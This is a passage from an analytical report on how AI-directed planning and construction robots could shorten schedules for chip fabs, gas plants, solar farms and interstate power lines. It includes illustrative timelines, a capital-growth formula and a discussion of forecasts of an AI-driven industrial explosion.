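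Sinha Roy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that digital models of this kind reduce schedule delays by about 20%. If a fab planned for 24 months would otherwise finish six months late, cutting the delay by 20% would save about five weeks, much less than cutting the whole schedule by 20%.

Virtual commissioning can't replace all the testing on site either, because engineers still have to adjust each real machine after it arrives.

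### Robots on solar farms

Solar farms suit robots because workers repeat the same few movements thousands of times. In March 2026 the robotics company Maximo finished installing 100 MW of panels at Bellefield, a 1 GW solar farm in California. Crews using its robots installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region, according to company figures in PV Tech's *You’re going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Maximo also says its robots reach full speed within weeks, compared with two or three months for ordinary crews. Maximo was building about 15% of the project's second phase, Oitzman reported in The Robot Report.

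Higher output per worker doesn't necessarily mean an earlier finish, because the builder may hire fewer people instead. Where workers are scarce, though, it could mean an earlier finish too.

Robots still install a tiny share of American solar panels. *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV in Q2* (Norman, 2026) reports that the US added 11.4 GW of solar in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The 100 MW that robots installed at Bellefield is less than 1% of that total.

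About 700 robots could install the 43.3 GW of large solar farms forecast for the United States in 2026. This estimate assumes that one robot installs 450 panels a shift, the middle of the 400 to 500 that Maximo's chief commercial officer said to expect, and works 250 shifts a year. It also assumes that each of the company's roughly 180,000 recorded installation cycles placed one panel. Each robot would then install about 62 MW a year.

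Australian trials have been smaller. At the Culcairn solar farm, a robot from Leapting laid nearly 10,000 panels in ten weeks, or about 200 per working day. *Reducing risk, boosting scale*, a summary by the law firm Hamilton Locke, reports that this was 25% faster than manual crews. If the panels were similar to those at Bellefield, the robot laid less than 2% of the 350 MW farm.

At the Goorambat East solar project, builders tried three robots, one for driving posts into the ground and two for laying panels. The project behind one of the panel robots aimed to make installation 3.5 times as efficient, according to *Luminous Robotics Scale for a Solar Future Deployment* by ARENA, the government agency that helped pay for that project. The contractor's project director told RenewEconomy that all three robots had met expectations (*Future of solar robots put finishing touches on large Victoria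 PV project*).

Panel installation at Goorambat East finished ahead of schedule with the robots' help, according to Farmer News' *Robots lend a hand in solar farm panel installation* (2025). This is better evidence than an hourly installation rate, but it covers only one stage of the project, and how much of the gain came from the robots is unclear. Australian solar projects take about 21 months to construct and commission. If laying panels took six of those months and was on the critical path, doubling the pace would save three months, but it would save no time if the farm had to wait for a grid connection anyway.

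### Work that varies more

Contractors can also use machines to move earth, weld pipes, mark where walls will go on floors and photograph finished work. Results for these jobs are harder to compare, because one machine's speed is a poor guide to how quickly the whole site progresses. A robot that marks out a floor in an hour instead of a day saves at most a day, and only if the next crew is ready to start. Inspection could save more time than it takes, because it can reveal faults before other crews cover them. Late inspections were one of the problems at Vogtle.

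Robots that can do many different jobs are improving quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Connecting pipes and cables to fab tools is a different and probably harder task. A large fab has about 100,000 such connections, so even a robot with the same success rate would leave about 4,000 to find and redo.

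General-purpose language models can now control robots too, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. On a building site, robots would also have to deal with mud, weather and other crews.

### Why has construction productivity grown so little?

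Construction has gained far less from earlier technology than other industries. Value added per hour worked in American construction grew by a factor of 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, compared with 8.6 in manufacturing and 16.1 in agriculture, according to McKinsey figures in a paper from the Aspen Institute (2025). NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* reports that homebuilding productivity is close to its 1930s level. Carmakers, by contrast, went from 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 to about 25 in 2020.

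Goldman Sachs' *Why has productivity in the US construction industry stagnated* finds that output per hour in construction has fallen by 0.6% a year since 1965, while in the wider economy it has risen by 1.6% a year. Over 60 years, those rates make construction about 30% less productive and the wider economy about 2.6 times as productive.

Some of the decline in productivity may be a measurement error, because official statistics can miss improvements in the quality of buildings. *3 Major Factors Limiting American Construction Productivity* (2026), from the home builders' trade association NAHB, cites a study that corrects for this and other problems. The correction reduces the yearly decline between 1990 and 2024 from 1.0% to 0.3%, which would reduce the total fall from about 29% to 10%. But the economists Goolsbee and Syverson conclude that the problem isn't a measurement error, according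 to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Even the corrected figures show no growth, so measurement error can't explain the gap with manufacturing.

In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues blame local land-use rules for the stagnation. These rules keep housing projects small, so building firms stay small too and have less reason to invest in new methods. Productivity boomed between 1940 and 1970, before the rules tightened, which suggests that nothing inherent to construction prevents progress. Assuming that half of the observed link between firm size and productivity is causal, D'Amico and colleagues calculate that American homebuilders would be about 60% more productive if they were as large as manufacturers.

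The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), whose members would benefit from looser land-use rules, reports that tighter rules explain 40% of the gap in productivity growth. Even by its estimate, other causes account for the other 60%.

The argument about small firms applies less well to fabs and power plants, whose builders are often large companies. A company building a $20 billion project can justify buying robots that a local homebuilder could not. But a robot designed for one plant may be of little use at the next if the plant design changes, and large projects still lose time to rework and to crews waiting for each other. Higher productivity would shorten projects most where the supply of skilled labour limits the pace of work.

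### Which delay does each tool affect?

None of these tools makes a turbine or transformer arrive sooner, and none supplies the money or customers that a project needs. Each affects a narrower part of the schedule:

| Tool | Delay it can shorten | What the project may still wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Grid study software | interconnection studies | grid upgrades and later study phases |
| AI that checks applications | interconnection paperwork | corrections by applicants, then the studies |
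| AI that drafts licence documents | permitting paperwork | expert checks and the regulator's decision |
| AI for engineering design | design before construction | permits, equipment and financing |
| Scheduling software | idle time between tasks | late deliveries and missing workers |
| Virtual commissioning | rework and testing on site | installation and adjustment of the real machines |
| Panel-laying robots | physical work on solar farms | the grid connection and large transformers |
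| Inspection robots | rework after hidden faults | crews to make the repairs |

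## Which delays could AI-directed industry remove, and which would remain?

If AI did all the planning and robots did most of the building, a new US fab might reach full output in about three years instead of nearly five. A gas plant ordered today would still take more than five years, because its turbine wouldn't arrive any sooner. A long interstate power line might take five and a half years, and most of that time would be spent getting people to agree.

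These numbers are illustrations. They come from three invented schedules whose task times are assumptions, though many follow figures from real projects.

### Three revised schedules

This section assumes that AI-directed industry arrives in two steps. First, AI does all the planning, design and management, including writing permit applications, ordering parts and directing human crews. Later, robots also do most of the physical work on site. The last column of each table shows what happens once suppliers also have robots and have expanded enough to clear their queues.

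All three schedules share these assumptions:

- The owner has money and customers from the first day.
- Officials, judges and landowners still make their own decisions under present laws.
- Nothing goes badly wrong, such as a bankruptcy or a lost lawsuit.

The fab's owner orders the tools on the first day:

| US fab (months) | Today | AI plans | Robots also build | Suppliers have expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
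| Permits and design | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shell and first cleanroom | 16 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the slowest tools | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Installing and testing the first tools | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| First wafers after | 38 | 30 | 27 | 16 |
| Ramp | 18 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Full output after | 56 | 42 | 35 | 24 |

The 38 months to first wafers today is Exyte's figure, but the split of the construction time is assumed. The ramp is the middle of the range C.C. Wei of TSMC gave. The 24-month wait for tools is a guess, since ASML expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028. With AI planning, permits and design take two months longer than in Taiwan, and construction makes up about half of the gap. The robots work close to the physical minimum.

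AI planning shortens the work on the building and its first tools by 12 months, but the first wafers come only eight months sooner because the lithography machine has not yet arrived when that work is done. Robots take another ten months off the same work but bring the first wafers forward by only three. If the slowest tools took 36 months to arrive instead of 24, reaching full output would take 62 months today and 47 with robots.

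Finishing the fab in eight months would also take about 6,600 robots, or fewer if factories did part of the work. This assumes that each robot works at human speed for 8,000 hours a year and that the fab requires about 35 million hours of work, the average of Exyte's estimates. The world made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026).

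The gas plant is a simple-cycle one whose owner orders the turbine now:

| Gas plant (months) | Today | AI plans | Robots also build | Suppliers have expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits, design and work before delivery | 28 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Wait for the turbine | 60 | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Work after delivery | 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| First power after | 72 | 70 | 65 | 29 |

AI planning saves two months and robots save five more. Halving the time taken by work before the turbine is delivered saves no time overall, because the site is ready years before the turbine. The largest saving, 36 months, comes entirely from the turbine maker clearing its queue. In the last column, making the turbine still takes two years, roughly the longest it could take now. If robots halved that as well, the plant would be running after 17 months.

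The power line is 500 miles long and crosses several states:

| Interstate line (months) | Today | AI plans | Robots also build | Suppliers have expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and agreeing who pays | 24 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Surveys, route and application | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Permits and land rights | 42 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Final engineering and construction | 36 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| In service after | 120 | 84 | 66 | 66 |

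The split of today's ten years is an assumption. AI shortens the studies and paperwork, but seasonal surveys, hearings and negotiations with hundreds of landowners still take time.

In the last two columns, agreements, permits and land rights take 45 of the 66 months. Faster suppliers would not move the finish date, because the developer orders the transformers two years before receiving the last permit. After a 30-month wait, the transformers arrive halfway through construction. A developer who ordered them only after receiving that permit would finish two years later.

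### Which delays would shrink first?

The earliest savings would come from cutting the time when nobody is doing useful work on the project. A drawing error now passes between several companies before anyone fixes it. An AI system that managed all of them could find the error and reissue the drawing within minutes, so the crew wouldn't have to stop. This would require no new factories or laws, but the companies would have to share their data.

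Queues for equipment would probably get longer before they got shorter. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers what would happen if AI could do any human job at a competitive cost. Binder expects a rush of investment in which builders of automated factories outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods rise at first. AI planning could let every owner prepare an order in a day, so preparing one quickly wouldn't put any owner ahead in the queue.

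Suppliers would then need time to catch up. GE Vernova expected to have at least 125 GW of gas turbines under contract by the end of 2026. To deliver them all within two years, it would have to make more than 60 GW a year, about three times its current target, even if nobody ordered another turbine. Its suppliers would have to expand too. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The last column of each table therefore probably describes projects that start several years after capable robots become common.

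Some of the remaining time is taken up by physical processes, such as the weeks or months a wafer spends in production. Testing would also remain, because a turbine's insurer will probably still want to see the machine run, however well AI predicts the results. In the last column for the fab, the ramp takes eight of the 24 months, and permits and design together take another eight.

### How building time limits growth

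These delays matter for a whole economy as well as for its individual projects, because a half-built factory can't help to build the next one. A simple formula shows how much. Suppose existing capital, meaning buildings and machines, produces *a* times its own amount of new capital each year, and new capital becomes usable after L years. Capital that starts work today was begun L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If the economy grows at a continuous rate r, it then had only e^(−rL) times as much capital as now, so:

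r = a × e^(−rL)

With a = 1 and L = 2, r is about 0.43 a year, and capital doubles in 1.6 years. If capital becomes ten times as productive (a = 10), r rises only to about 1.1, and capital doubles in about seven and a half months.

| Delay before capital is usable | Doubling time if a = 1 (months) | Doubling time if a = 10 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 11.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 14.7 | 4.8 |
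| 2 years | 19.5 | 7.5 |

Making capital ten times as productive makes growth ten times as fast if there is no construction delay, but only 2.6 times as fast if the delay is two years. An economy therefore gains more from faster construction as its capital becomes more productive.

L is shorter than the construction time on a typical project. If an owner spends evenly over two years of construction, the first materials sit for two years before the project is finished and the last for almost no time, so L, the average wait, is one year. Fabs have an even shorter delay for their size because the expensive machines arrive near the end.

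A permit application ties up very little capital, and owners can apply years ahead. But if the economy doubled every year and approval took five years, owners would have to apply for 32 times as much capacity as they were opening at the time, and the permitting agencies' workload would double every year.

The formula ignores that capital wears out, that people consume part of what it produces, and that miners extract the best ore first. It also treats all capital as interchangeable, as if a surplus of steel could make up for a shortage of turbine blades. Each of these simplifications makes growth look faster than it would be. The formula also keeps technology fixed, which probably makes growth look slower.

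### Could a whole economy double every year?

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) fills in many of these gaps. It uses US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each uses. Binder replaces all human labour with computing and robots that cost $30,000 each, keeps today's production methods, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

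With an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment, output doubles in 1.2 years if plants run at the level they could sustain in an emergency, and in nine months if they run without stopping. Both times are for an economy that reinvests everything it produces. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half would double every 20 months.

For comparison, China's economy grew at around 10% a year during its fastest decades, fast enough to double in about seven years. Binder responds to such comparisons that no country has ever been able to manufacture workers. An economy that builds more factories today soon runs out of workers to staff them, so it consumes about four-fifths of its output rather than investing it.

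*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* calculates that energy output would double about four years after full automation and again roughly two years later. The first doubling would take longer because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. If people saved 30% of output and new capital took a year to become useful, the first doubling would take nearly seven years. Machinery and metal production could double within months. Energy is slower because it is already a large part of the economy and power plants need so much capital.

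The weak point is the short delay of six months for structures, which corresponds to about a year of construction. Even the robot-built fab takes 16 months from groundbreaking to full output once its suppliers have expanded. Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai factory as current best practice and expects round-the-clock robot crews to match or beat it. That expectation is reasonable for a car factory, but most power equipment and chips come from plants that are harder to build.

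Industry-wide averages can also hide a bottleneck. Commenters on *Part 1* suggested that chip production, particularly the lithography machines, might delay everything else. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity can make up for long lead times. He accepted that he might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

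Gas turbines are some evidence for the commenters' view. In Binder's model, the machinery industry, which includes turbine makers, doubles within months, but GE Vernova plans to take about four years to raise its turbine output by half. A fully automated boom would remove some of the company's reasons for caution, but it would still have to wait for more furnaces and presses to be built.

Oil could become scarce too. Binder estimates that making the capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust oil reserves. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

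Denain and Rivière estimate robot production from the supply of parts. They assume that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money is no constraint. On those assumptions, factories could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million looks plausible. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer factories could supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all their output went to humanoids.

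In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are in use about four years after full automation, which is fast but compatible with the upper part of that range. Denain and Rivière assume that people still run the factories, so their estimate could be too low if AI manages them instead. Their forecasts also depend on robots becoming useful, which can't be predicted from how long factories take to build.

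Other estimates that assume full automation are similar. Binder includes *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, among them. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build things atom by atom. The first phase resembles the "AI plans" column above, where the savings are modest.

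By the growth formula, for an economy to double every week, existing capital would have to produce about 730 times its own amount of new capital each year if new capital took a month to become usable, or 72 times if it took a week. Weekly doubling would therefore need machines that copy themselves within days, which nothing like today's fabs or power plants could do.

### Would people and institutions set the pace?

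Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but they expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit its effects more than its abilities do. They criticise the view that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. They attribute it to many heads of AI companies and link to an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic as an example.

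That essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), is more cautious about the physical world than this suggests. Amodei lists the speed of the outside world as one limit on what intelligence can achieve, because experiments on cells or hardware take a minimum amount of time however clever the experimenter is. He also lists laws and human reluctance, though he expects intelligence to find ways around many limits eventually.

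*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, says AI's transformative effects will take decades. He points out that organisations, business models and laws have to change before a technology spreads, and compares this to the electrification of factories.

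Factories might take less time to benefit from robots than they took to benefit from electric motors. Many factory owners first swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they laid out factories around small motors on each machine. The layout of an old plant designed for human workers would limit the gains from robots in the same way. But a growing economy would put most of its robots in new plants, where there is no old layout to change.

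Binder compares AI workers to newly arrived skilled labourers, whom firms can hire without reorganising first. He also argues that a few years of slow adoption are trivial compared with the uncertainty over when such AI will exist. That may be true when predicting the date of an industrial boom, but it doesn't help estimate how long the boom would take once the AI had arrived.

The three schedules partly support each side. Human decisions take up two-thirds of the robot-built power line's schedule, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. They hardly affect the gas plant's schedule, because the owner is waiting for a machine. An economy that needed more electricity could put power plants beside its factories and build few long lines.

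Another objection is that some tasks may be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. The arithmetic is right even if no task can substitute for another, provided that people can learn the remaining one. But it applies to the output of a whole economy. A single project may be waiting for one particular person, such as a landowner whose signature it needs, and freeing other workers wouldn't shorten that wait.

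Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the broader criticism that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder calculates how quickly an economy could grow if its owners wanted to expand it as fast as they could, but doesn't estimate whether they would want to.

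### Could old factories be converted?

Converting an existing factory can save a lot of time in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, compared with two years or more for building a new factory. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant to make electric vehicles. In China, conversion saves little time because builders can finish a new factory almost as quickly.

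Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to 37 plants the size of Ford's. Many existing car plants would be suitable because assembling cars is similar enough to assembling robots. Using these plants for robots would reduce the country's car production in the meantime, unless they were already idle.

Conversion would do much less for the economy as a whole. Binder tested this by adding an option to the model in *Part 2* to break up existing buildings and equipment and reuse their parts. Even when reuse recovered an unrealistically large share of their value, energy output doubled at most a few months sooner. Most existing capital is still producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing.

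These findings are compatible because the first covers the start of robot production and the second covers everything that has to follow. In the three schedules, a converted car plant could not serve as a fab because its floor would vibrate too much and its air would be too dirty. It could make turbine casings but not the largest forgings, which need special presses. The best candidates for reuse are old power stations, which may already have a grid connection, and existing power lines.

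### Could AI design around slow equipment?

A buyer who needs electricity could choose an off-grid solar and battery system instead of a gas plant. Newkirk and colleagues estimated that such a system takes 24 months if land is available, compared with 72 for the gas plant ordered now. Switching could save the owner 48 months, nearly seven times as much as AI planning and robot builders together save on the gas plant. AI could help by finding the land and checking thousands of designs, but owners can make this change today.

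Redesigning the scarce machine itself is slower. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* notes that transformer makers could use aluminium windings instead of copper, which would make a transformer about 1.3 times as large and heavy. This would avoid a copper shortage, but the core would still need special steel. People who can wind large coils would also still be scarce, though robots might eventually do the winding.

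Robot makers may be able to avoid a bottleneck in small gears in a similar way. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied that, demand for small gears could triple. But Denain and Rivière point out that better software has already let robots with simple grippers do precise work. Robots in warehouses and light factories may not need dexterous hands.

The wait for lithography machines is probably the hardest delay to remove. A commenter on *Part 1* suggested that manufacturers could expand production of older chips much faster than production of chips that need extreme ultraviolet machines. Older chips use more electricity for the same computing, so relying on them would shorten the wait for lithography machines but add a wait for more power plants. A completely new way of printing circuits would need its own machines, and would probably take longer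 than the five to seven years TSMC allows for a new process on familiar tools.

### Would governments waive the rules?

Binder expects rules to slow an industrial boom but doubts that they could stop it. If one US state kept the robots out, the factories would go to another state, and the same would happen between countries. Few governments would accept falling two years behind a rival, because if both economies doubled every year, the rival would produce four times as much, including weapons.

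Rules have failed to hold back a profitable technology before. From the 1780s Britain tried to keep its new textile machines to itself by banning their export and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. But smugglers took machines and drawings abroad, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned the bans.

Some places may also have weaker rules to begin with. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a boom across all of industry would favour countries such as China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base and more permissive regulation. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to build the most capable AI but still win the industrial one.

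American governments have already relaxed some rules for urgent projects, including subsidised fabs and xAI's turbines in Mississippi. But a federal judge has rejected the turbine exemption, so one branch of government may overturn a waiver granted by another. The federal government also froze permits for wind farms in 2025, despite competition with China.

Permit waivers would also do little for projects that are waiting for equipment. Suppose a robot-built fab needed no permits and its design took only three months. With today's suppliers, the fab would not open any sooner, because the slowest tools would still take 24 months to arrive. Once suppliers had expanded, the waiver would save one month.

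The power line would gain far more, but not from competition between states, because an interstate line needs every state on its route to agree, whereas a fab can move to a state that wants it. A national government could choose the route itself and take the land. If that cut the 45 months of agreements and permits to 12, robots could finish the line by month 33. At present, waiting for the last transformers would delay completion until month 36, even if the developer had ordered them on the first day.
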